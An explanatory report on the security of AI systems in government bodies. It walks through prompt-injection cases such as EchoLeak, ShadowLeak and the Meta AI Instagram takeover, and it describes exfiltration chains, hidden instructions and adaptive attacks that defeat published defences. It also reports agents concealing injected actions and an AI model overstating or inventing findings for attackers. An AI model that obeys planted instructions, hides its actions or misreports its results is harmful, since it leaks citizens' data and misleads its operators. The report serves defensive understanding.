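# Cybersecurity of AI systems in public bodies: exposure, monitoring and operator training

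## AI systems in public bodies and the people who attack them

The cybersecurity of AI systems in public bodies protects the AI that ministries, agencies, councils and other government organisations use. Attackers may try to steal data through that AI, change what it does or stop it from working. Much of this protection is ordinary computer security. An AI system runs on servers, communicates over networks and holds passwords, so the older ways of breaking into a computer work on it too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* takes this position. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

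AI systems bring two new security problems to public bodies. First, their output depends on the text they receive, and much of that text comes from strangers whose letters a public body has no right to refuse. Second, the *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) for the Irish public sector, notes that an AI system's behaviour can shift after installation as suppliers update the model and new data arrive. Weaknesses can therefore emerge in a system that passed its first checks.

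### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, accounts and tools around it, although people often say "AI" when they mean the model alone. A model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. Most current assistants are built around a language model, which produces text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. A model cannot open a file or post a letter by itself, so how far an attacker can get depends largely on the rest of the system.

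In a hypothetical city benefits office, an AI system reads incoming mail, retrieves case files, drafts replies and can update case records. A claimant writes that her rent has gone up, and a scanner turns the letter into text. The software finds her case number and fetches her file from a database, along with the office's rules on housing costs. Fetching documents and placing them in the model's input so that it can answer from them is called retrieval. The software then joins the office's standing instructions, the letter, the file and the rules into one input. The model continues that text, and the continuation is the draft reply.

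The instructions and the letter therefore reach the model by the same route. According to NCSC-IE, models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process. This allows prompt injection, in which text in a letter or file makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can also act earlier through poisoning, which means planting data that changes what the model learns or what the system retrieves.

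The model updates the record through a tool, a function that the office's programmers have described to it, such as one that changes the rent figure in a case. When the model's output contains a request for that function in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the function through an account. The account has a password or digital key and a set of permissions, which are rights to read certain data or perform certain actions. The database checks whether the account may make the change, but not whether the change makes sense or whose letter prompted it.

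The logs record the letter, the retrieved documents, the model's output and every use of a tool. Investigators depend on them after an attack. The logs also hold copies of the claimants' data, which makes them worth stealing, so NCSC-IE lists them among the assets at risk. Some systems also keep a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one task to the next.

The same parts can make up an assistant or an agent. An assistant gives its output to a person. In the benefits office, the draft would appear on the screen of an operator (a member of staff who runs, uses or supervises the system), and she would correct the rent figure herself. An agent takes actions through tools without a person directing each step. When a new letter arrives, the software starts the task and changes the record itself. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents pursue loosely specified goals, make multi-step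 plans and in some cases create further agents for parts of the work. Both arrangements may use the same model, but they differ in their tools and permissions, which an administrator can change without altering the model.

The six agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Benefits records are sensitive, so an office that lets its AI system update them goes beyond that advice.

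The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses two tools to read about 25,000 scanned letters a day, as described in its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The software first removes personal data. One tool then looks for signs that a writer may be in danger, such as mentions of suicide or domestic violence, and lists those letters for trained staff, who can open the original. The other gives each remaining letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address". Neither tool makes or influences decisions about entitlement, and the platform has no connection to the internet. A letter that misled these tools could be sent to the wrong queue or keep a person at risk off the list, but it could not redirect a payment.

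DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a similar tool for online messages from people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit. A model flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm. Staff used to do this by hand, which took over 24 hours. Case managers can remove the model's flags or add their own. Unlike DWP's tool, the invented city office's system writes to claimants and can alter their records.

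### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms by which of three aims they defeat.

Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the data can read it. Suppose a man writes to the benefits office and quotes his former partner's case number instead of his own. The system retrieves her file, and the reply mentions the address she moved to in order to get away from him. He did not have to break into anything, because the system's account had permission to read every file and nobody had set it to check whether the file belonged to the person writing.

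Integrity means that data and systems stay accurate and that nobody changes them without authority. A thief might send forged letters that lead the agent to replace the bank details in forty case records, so that the month's payments go to him. Apart from the theft, staff could not rely on any of the records that the agent's account had touched until the office had checked them all.

Availability means that the service works when people need it. An attacker could submit thousands of very long documents, using so much computing time that the system becomes very slow or uses up its budget. Genuine letters would then be delayed, and a family whose claim is among them could miss a rent payment. NCSC-IE lists this weakness as "unbounded consumption", meaning that the system does not limit the resources that requests can use.

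A single compromise can defeat all three aims, because an agent connects systems that used to be separate. NCSC-IE illustrates this with an imagined tax office whose agents sort cases, apply rules and take follow-up action. A criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents. The agents then skip fraud checks and issue false refunds, which is a loss of integrity, and taxpayers' data leaks out through their connections to other systems, which is a loss of confidentiality. Finally, the investigation and repairs disrupt the office's work, which reduces availability.

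### The attackers and their aims

Public bodies attract more attacks than any other kind of organisation in the European Union. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that public administration accounted for 31.8% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, compared with 8.5% for business services. *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape Public Administration* (Bakatsis, 2025) gives the fullest breakdown of the attackers, based on 586 publicly reported incidents from 2024. Its figures cover all attacks on public bodies, whether or not AI was involved.

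Activists, or hacktivists, accounted for nearly 63% of the incidents. They want to draw attention to a cause or punish a government for its policies, and they usually use distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unreachable. One pro-Russian group, NoName057(16), was behind 46% of the DDoS attacks. Most were short and did little damage. Activists also steal data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist, a user of the company's Claude models, who targeted European political parties and took about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions.

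Criminals, who account for about 16%, want money. They lock an organisation's files with ransomware and demand payment, or steal data to sell or to extort its owner. A benefits office attracts them because it holds bank details and identity numbers and makes a steady stream of payments. Lately they have also become interested in the AI systems themselves. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a victim's key to a commercial AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

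State-aligned groups made up only 2.5%. They are well funded and patient, and they mostly want intelligence, though some aim to disrupt services or weaken trust in a government. Some states work through proxies, outside groups that act in the state's interest and let it deny involvement. Even a city benefits office could interest a spy, because its files show where people live, whom they live with and how short of money they are. In 2026 Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

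These percentages measure how often attacks come to public notice, and they are a poor guide to harm. Bakatsis worked from open sources, which are more likely to record a ministry's website going down than competent spying. He found that data breaches and ransomware, though fewer, did more damage than DDoS attacks. Local bodies face a different mix of attacks from central government. Intrusions made up 58% of the incidents against them and DDoS attacks 35%, and municipalities were the most common local target. A city benefits office therefore has more reason to fear data theft and ransomware than the overall figures suggest.

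Insiders do not appear in that breakdown. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation granted, perhaps for money or over a grudge. ASD's ACSC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad rights to change files. An insider who has no right to delete the firewall's logs asks the agent to install an update and, in the same sentence, to clear the logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both. NCSC-IE also counts people who mean no harm, such as a caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot that the office never approved. An outsider who gains control of an agent also gains its legitimate access, and so is in much the same position as a dishonest employee.

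### Attacks on AI, manipulation of its answers, and attacks carried out with AI

Discussions of "AI and cybersecurity" often treat three different problems as one. The first is an attack on an AI system, in which someone targets the data it can reach, the actions it can take or the service it provides. The forged letters that changed the bank details are an example. The second is manipulation of an AI system's answers, which doesn't require access to the system. For example, someone publishes a false account of the eligibility rules on an ordinary website, the benefits office's assistant retrieves it, and claimants receive wrong advice even though every part of the system is working as designed. The third is an attack carried out with AI that the attacker owns or has stolen access to. The target may be an old payroll server in an office that has never used AI. The security of AI systems in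 public bodies concerns the first two problems. The third affects these systems mainly by making every kind of attack cheaper.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented state attack carried out with AI. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using its programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from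 state services to lone individuals. The Russian group that took the identity records used AI at every stage of its operations, against more than 20 organisations that included ministries, embassies and defence bodies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and picked its most notable cases, so its reports cannot show how common such attacks are. They do weaken the assumption, on which many small public bodies have relied, that only a state could mount a long and technically difficult intrusion and that no state would bother with them.

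## How wider deployment increases exposure

Exposure means the ways an attacker could reach an AI system and what they could do once inside. Every system that a public body adds brings its own inputs, accounts and suppliers, so exposure tends to rise as deployment spreads. An agent that can change claimants' bank details adds much more exposure than a tool that drafts press releases from published documents.

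### How far adoption has gone

NASCIO, the association of chief information officers (CIOs) of the American states and territories, runs one of the few surveys of AI in government that repeat the same question from one year to the next. Of the 51 CIOs who answered *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) in the summer of 2025, 82% said that employees in their own organisation used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

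The 82% figure is the share of offices where somebody uses the tools, not the share of staff who use them, so a state with five users among 400 employees counts the same as a state where everyone is a user. The question covered only the CIO's own organisation, and an IT department has probably adopted the tools faster than a benefits office or a prison service. Most of the uses were internal, such as summarising legislation, translating and writing code, but some states had begun to offer the public chatbots that answer questions about licences, unemployment and benefits. Although 90% of the CIOs reported pilot projects, only 41% said that their state had adopted procurement terms for generative AI.

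The evidence for Ireland is much weaker. NCSC-IE invited 77 people from public bodies to answer a survey, and 12 replied, from eight government departments and four agencies. One person's answer moves a result by eight percentage points, and people who reply to a security agency may think about security more than those who don't. The results therefore cannot be generalised to the Irish public sector. About seven of the twelve planned to pilot new AI tools within a year and six planned to expand the tools they had, but only three planned new security controls. Some may have thought their existing controls sufficient, since three-quarters reported having policies and at least basic protection.

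### More text from outsiders, more permissions for software

In the hypothetical benefits office, the AI system at first received text from strangers only by post. Suppose the office then adds a public chatbot, lets the agent search the web to check local rents, and connects it to the caseworkers' email. An attacker now has four ways to reach the system. ASD's ACSC and its partners single out web search because it puts outside material directly into the model's input. An attacker can publish a page where the agent is likely to find it, without writing to the office.

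Malicious text that gets into one system can also spread to others. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes Morris II, a demonstration in which a malicious email entered the database that an email assistant drew on. The assistant then wrote emails containing sensitive information and the same malicious text. An office could therefore receive the text from a colleague's assistant even if the attacker never emailed that office.

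In *Prompt Injections* (March 2026), the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, judged that prompt injection was probably a growing threat to American state and local governments. The forecast is reasonable, but it is based on how widely those governments had adopted generative AI, how easily the attacks work and how interested attackers are, rather than on a count of attacks on public bodies.

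Misleading text does more harm when the system that reads it can take more actions. If an agent reads from three sources and can use four tools, an attacker has 12 combinations of source and tool to try. Adding a fourth source raises the total to 16, and adding a fifth tool then raises it to 20. Some combinations would be harmless, but somebody has to check each one, so the work grows faster than the number of sources and tools.

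Permissions also tend to accumulate. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered risky, and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, because the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the logs.

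In this pattern, which security specialists call a "confused deputy", someone with few access rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. The example is invented, but every step in it is an ordinary administrative decision. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but they would also have required more setup and caused more interruptions.

### Unapproved use

Some exposure comes from staff using AI tools without their organisation's knowledge or approval, a practice often called shadow AI. A caseworker with forty letters to answer might paste them into a free chatbot on her phone. The office cannot restrict what the chatbot keeps and has no log of what she sent. If the supplier has a data breach, the office will not hear about it, and would not know which claimants to warn if it did.

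Eleven of the twelve Irish respondents were concerned about unapproved use, seven of them very concerned. Their answers measure concern among people responsible for technology and are weak evidence of how many staff use unapproved tools. The American figures don't clearly show this either. NASCIO attributes the jump to 82% partly to how easily anyone can access the technology, "sanctioned or otherwise", so the figure may include unapproved tools. Although 84% of states said they kept an inventory of their uses of generative AI, an inventory that relies on agencies to report their projects will miss a chatbot that a caseworker uses on their phone without telling the agency.

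Banning language models may not reduce exposure much. In half of the Irish organisations, only some staff had access to language models that run on a supplier's servers. NCSC-IE regards this as sensible caution in some cases, and in others as a gap that leads to more unapproved use. A caseworker without access who sees a colleague use a model to finish the day's letters by noon has a strong reason to find a tool of her own. Giving her an approved tool would add to the office's known exposure but might reduce its total exposure, because the office could log and limit her use.

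### Behaviour that changes after an update

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, moved its chatbot Tessa to a generative AI system. Tessa then gave people harmful advice about dieting, and the charity suspended it. NCSC-IE attributes the failure to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. No attacker was involved, but security tests also go out of date when a system is updated. If the benefits office tests its agent against 200 malicious letters and the agent resists 198, that result no longer applies once the supplier replaces the model. The new model may be better overall and still fail on letters that the old one resisted.

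Wider deployment increases the amount of testing needed. Fifty systems, each with four model updates a year, would need 200 rounds of testing annually. NCSC-IE found that few organisations had AI-specific monitoring, which might catch what the tests missed. Postponing updates is also risky, because the old version may contain flaws that attackers already know about.

### The chance of at least one compromise

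A short formula shows how small risks add up across many systems. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises one system in a year, and *n* the number of systems. Each system gets through the year safely with a chance of 1−*p*. If the systems are independent, meaning that the fate of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1−*p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one compromise is whatever remains:

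1 − (1−*p*)^*n*

If a government runs 50 independent AI systems, each with a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%. With ten such systems, it would be 18.3%. The government with 50 systems should therefore expect a compromise in most years, even though the manager of each system could truthfully report a low risk. If the systems are connected, an attacker who compromises one may be able to reach the rest.

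The same formula applies to repeated attempts on a single system, with *p* as the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* as the number of attempts. If a filter stops 99% of malicious letters, each letter has a 1% chance of getting through, and an attacker who sends 100 has a 63.4% chance that at least one does. Letters cost little to send, and in a mailroom that scans 25,000 a day, as DWP does, a hundred strange ones spread over a month would be easy to overlook.

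Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Sending the same letter 100 times to software that always responds the same way achieves no more than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the letter can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives. The defender can reduce *n* as well as *p*. If staff notice the pattern and block the sender after ten letters, the attacker's chance of success falls to 9.6%.

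### One flaw in many systems

The 63.6% figure holds only if the systems are independent, and often they aren't. Public bodies buy from the same suppliers, and products with different names may run on the same model. Suppose all 50 systems share one flaw, an attacker has a 2% chance of exploiting it in a given year, and there is no other way in. The chance of a compromise then falls from 63.6% to 2%, but a compromise would affect all 50 systems at once.

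| | 50 independent systems | 50 systems with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one falls in a year | 63.6% | 2% |
| Chance that five or more fall in a year | about 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 fall in a year | practically zero | 2% |
| Expected number of compromised systems a year | 1 | 1 |

Each of the 50 independent systems has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and the others have a 2% chance of all 50 being compromised together, so both governments would average one compromised system a year over the long run. The two governments would look the same in a risk register that recorded only this average. With independent systems, a government would deal with a compromise in most years, usually in one office at a time, and colleagues elsewhere could help. The other government might go decades without trouble and then find that every office had stopped paying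 benefits in the same week, with no unaffected office to lend staff or take over urgent cases. Real governments fall somewhere between the two, because each system has both its own weaknesses and shared ones.

A shared product can spread a problem quickly. Help Net Security reports that in July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant, contained instructions for the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Every organisation that installed the update received the same instructions. Amazon issued a corrected version two days later. Such tampering requires access to the supplier, but a mistake in a shared component can expose just as many users. NCSC-IE cites a flaw in Langflow, a software package for building AI systems, that left thousands of installations open to attack. It also warns that a compromise of one company that supplies live data to AI systems could disrupt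 several public services at once.

### The surge in recorded flaws in 2026

AI systems run on ordinary software, and the number of known flaws in it rose sharply in 2026. In mid-November, Loupia (2026) reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the organisations that assign reference numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that made the count, says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

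Microsoft's monthly updates show the same jump. The company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), a report on the specialist news site Krebs on Security. The site's November report, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), put the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 fixes a month.

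Most of the flaws in these figures probably existed already, so the figures do not mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. Finding a flaw is also the first step towards removing it. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, more organisations may now issue the official numbers, which would raise the total by itself. A few entries are also false. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a flaw in the database program SQLite that an AI had invented, but that still carried the maximum severity score of 10. The American and Dutch cyber security authorities repeated the warning and withdrew it only after SQLite's creator pressed them.

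Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Krebs on Security noted that by October only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year on the list of exploited flaws maintained by the US cyber security agency CISA. An office that installed the fixes for those 26 flaws first would have dealt with the most urgent part of the problem.

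But a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's 1.4% comes to 1,363 flaws. Google's count is far lower but also rising. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. According to Cornelißen, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The delay can be much shorter once someone publishes working attack code. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using such code began within 48 hours of its release. An office that installs updates once a quarter can leave a published flaw open for about 90 days, which is less than the 2025 median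 but more than the 2026 one.

### Whether central services and AI-assisted repair can lower exposure

Some of these developments could help defenders. A government could run one well-protected AI service for all its offices, and AI could fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

One argument for a central service is the shortage of specialists. Six of the twelve Irish respondents said they lacked access to staff with the necessary skills, and a small council is unlikely to be able to hire them. A central team could test each model update once for everyone, keep one set of logs and install a fix for all offices on the same day. Suppose this reduces the yearly chance of compromise from 2% to 0.5%. The expected number of compromised systems then falls from one a year to a quarter of one, although all 50 would still be compromised together. On these invented figures, the central service is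 the better choice unless losing 50 offices at once does more than four times the harm of losing 50 separately. It would not do that much harm for press releases, but it might for benefit payments, because the offices could no longer cover for one another. A service that holds 50 offices' data is also a more attractive target, and more attempted attacks would offset some of the reduction in risk.

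Separate purchasing gives less protection than it seems to. If fifty councils each choose their own assistant and most of the products run on the same two or three models, the councils are exposed to the same flaws but have no shared security team to deal with them. The case for central services is therefore stronger than it would be if the councils' systems were independent. That case rests on reasoning, because there appears to be no published comparison of how often public bodies with central AI services and those with their own are compromised. It also depends on what the central service connects to. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, reports that former US officials and security experts think ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could all open paths into government networks. A central AI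 service that reads from an old payroll database through a contractor's software would have at least two of those problems.

Microsoft credits AI with helping to fix flaws as well as find them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that, for now, AI helps people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects that developers will eventually use such tools when writing software, which would make code harder to attack than ever. He has a commercial interest because he runs Google's security products business, but he also warns that the transition brings "a critical window of risk".

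For a public body, the length of that window depends largely on its own staff. AI can help find flaws and write fixes faster, but the office still has to test and install each update. Krebs on Security reports warnings that Microsoft's huge batches of updates put extra strain on security teams, which often have to check that an update won't break other programs. The volunteers and small teams who maintain free software are under pressure too. Cornelißen reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began in October to handle all but its most serious flaw reports in public so that more people could help.

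In June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws according to risk. Agencies must consider whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst case the agency has three days to fix the flaw and check for a break-in. A well-staffed ministry, or a council that uses a good central service, might manage that and end up safer than before. A council with one technician probably won't, and attackers can use each published fix to learn where to look in the systems it hasn't yet updated.

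Faster repair also leaves in place one of the main causes of exposure, which is that language models fail to separate instructions from other text. Programmers cannot fix this by correcting a faulty line of code. Help Net Security, summarising the Center for Internet Security's research, reports that training a model to resist malicious instructions helps but does not protect it sufficiently. Even if an office installs every update on the day it appears, its agent could still follow malicious instructions in a stranger's letter.

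## Hidden instructions in the material an AI system reads

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, an attacker types malicious text straight into an AI system, such as a council's public chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text into something the system will read later, such as a letter, an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the larger worry for most public bodies because the attacker needs no account, and the system may act on the text with the permissions of an unwitting caseworker.

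### How a letter becomes an instruction

Suppose a thief writes to the benefits office in the name of a real claimant. Most of the letter reports a rent increase, but the thief has added a paragraph in small, pale print that a caseworker would probably skip. In it, the thief imitates a notice from the office to its own software and asks for the claimant's payments to go to another bank account. The scanner turns the whole page into text, including that paragraph.

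The software joins each letter to the office's standing instructions and the case file, then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the tokens as one sequence. The programmers may have put the heading "Letter from claimant" above the letter, but the heading also consists of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a rule that tokens above it are instructions and tokens below it are only information.

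The model continues the text it is given one token at a time. Its training has made it likely to carry out instructions, and the pale paragraph looks like one. The model may therefore call the tool that changes bank details, with the thief's account number filled in. If it does, the change goes through because the agent's account has permission to make it, and the next payment goes to the thief.

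The attack can fail if the model ignores the paragraph or points it out in its draft, and a small change in wording can determine whether the attack works. When it does work, the caseworker may see nothing odd. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), an experiment on four models, found that an injection's visibility in the final answer depends on whether the agent goes back to the user's task afterwards. In the benefits office, an agent that did so would produce a correct and polite draft about the new rent. The experiment covered single exchanges, and a user might notice more over a longer conversation.

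### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers who hear of prompt injection often take it for a new version of SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language most software uses to send commands to databases. For example, the benefits office's website might have a box for a case number, and its software might paste whatever a visitor types into a command that fetches the matching file. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can add their own command, and the database may return every file it holds.

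A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a gap for the case number, and the database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text, which can then only fill the gap. If the visitor types SQL, the database searches for a case with that text as its number and finds none. This protection works for any text, so the office doesn't need to predict what attackers will write.

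*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no enforceable separation between commands and data. A database treats the two differently, so a programmer can keep them apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A model also has to interpret a letter to find the rent figure in it, whereas a database can store the figure without interpreting it. An office using the model therefore cannot stop the letter from influencing the output without making the system useless.

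David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". After an ordinary confused-deputy attack, like the one on the purchasing agent described earlier, programmers can fix the privileged program so that nobody can misuse it again. He argues that they cannot do this with a language model, so organisations have to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should not use language models where the remaining security risk would be unacceptable.

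He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, because organisations are now building language models into most kinds of software. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. It took about a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made the attack rare.

### EchoLeak: an email that could take files out of an office

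The best-documented indirect injection against a widely used office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how it worked in *EchoLeak*.

The attacker sends an employee an email worded as an ordinary business request. Microsoft had a filter that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, but it let this email through because the text appeared to address the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot about a confidential project, for example, Copilot retrieves the project files and also the email, because it seems relevant. This puts the attacker's text and the confidential files in the same input.

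The email's instructions lead Copilot to add an image to its answer. The address from which the browser fetches the image contains confidential details from the files. Copilot had a second filter that removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed the format the attacker had chosen. The browser automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the details out.

As a further safeguard, Copilot's window would load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's. However, a Microsoft Teams service was approved and would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers routed the image through it. The employee did not click on anything. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so all the employee might notice was a broken image.

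Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public that June, and reported no known use against customers. The company rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a Gmail inbox. Hidden text in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's address, and the researchers reported success in all their repeated tests. The request came from the AI service's servers, so the user's browser and the organisation's monitoring might have no record of it.

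EchoLeak required several safeguards to fail in a row, and skilled people had to look for the gap in each, so it was harder to carry out than sending a letter with instructions hidden in pale text. But those safeguards were all designed to catch malicious text on its way in or out. None of them kept a stranger's email and a confidential file out of the same input.

### The takeover of Instagram accounts

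Real attackers have exploited a simpler weakness. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* recounts that in March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance. At the end of May, instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, that showed the method. The attacker appeared to connect from near the victim's home town, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which the attacker used to set a new password.

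The hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also took short account names that they said could sell for more than half a million dollars in total. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) puts the number of affected accounts in the tens of thousands. Meta said it had fixed the problem.

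In this attack, the assistant did a job that Meta had given it the power to do, for a person who had no right to ask, which makes it a plain case of a confused deputy. The attacker hid no text and did not have to override the assistant's instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argued on his blog (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026) that the attack barely counts as prompt injection. It is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals use hidden instructions. The tampered Amazon Q update described earlier was closer to an attack of that kind.

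The Instagram case may still be the more useful warning for a public body. A benefits office that lets its public chatbot change a claimant's email address would have the same weakness, and a criminal could find it by asking the chatbot to make the change. The hackers said their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

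### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. The office's standing instructions come first, then the caseworker's request, and instructions in a letter or web page have no authority. The developer shows the model many inputs in which a document contains an instruction, and rewards it for completing the original task and ignoring the planted instruction. An instruction hidden in pale text then becomes less likely to change the model's output.

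Another defence marks outside text as data. The software puts special characters or tags around the letter, and the standing instructions tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend such tags for emails from outside an organisation. A related technique repeats the caseworker's request after the letter, so that it comes last in the input.

These methods cost less than redesigning a system, and David C accepts that they make attacks harder. But attacks can still succeed, because a tag around a letter is more text in the same sequence, and an unusual letter may overcome a model's training to prefer the office's instructions. He is more sceptical of software that blocks known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims that it stops prompt injection.

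### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published defences looked strong. Their developers had usually tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks, and often found that almost none succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences with methods chosen to suit each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting harmful content.

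The researchers' main automated method is a loop in which a program proposes several attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the variations. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting, which marks outside text, in as few as 1% of cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded in over 95%. Defending the model by repeating the user's request after the outside text did no better. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, the reported attack success rate was 2%, but it rose to 96% under the adaptive attack. Separate detectors,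 which screen text before the model reads it, also failed in most cases. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected group of tasks, and the human attackers together succeeded on all of them.

The study tested whether an attacker with plenty of time and computing power could break each defence, but did not measure how much effort a break would take. In some tests the attacking program could also see the detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. A thief who posts letters to a benefits office gets much less feedback, perhaps only a reply two weeks later. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

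Lack of feedback protects a system less when the attacker can practise elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company trained to attack other models. In one test, it targeted an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal who knows which commercial assistant a council uses could buy the same product and rehearse on it, and the council would see only the final version of the letter.

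### How often attacks succeed

The largest public measurement of this vulnerability comes from a competition at the end of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

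Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

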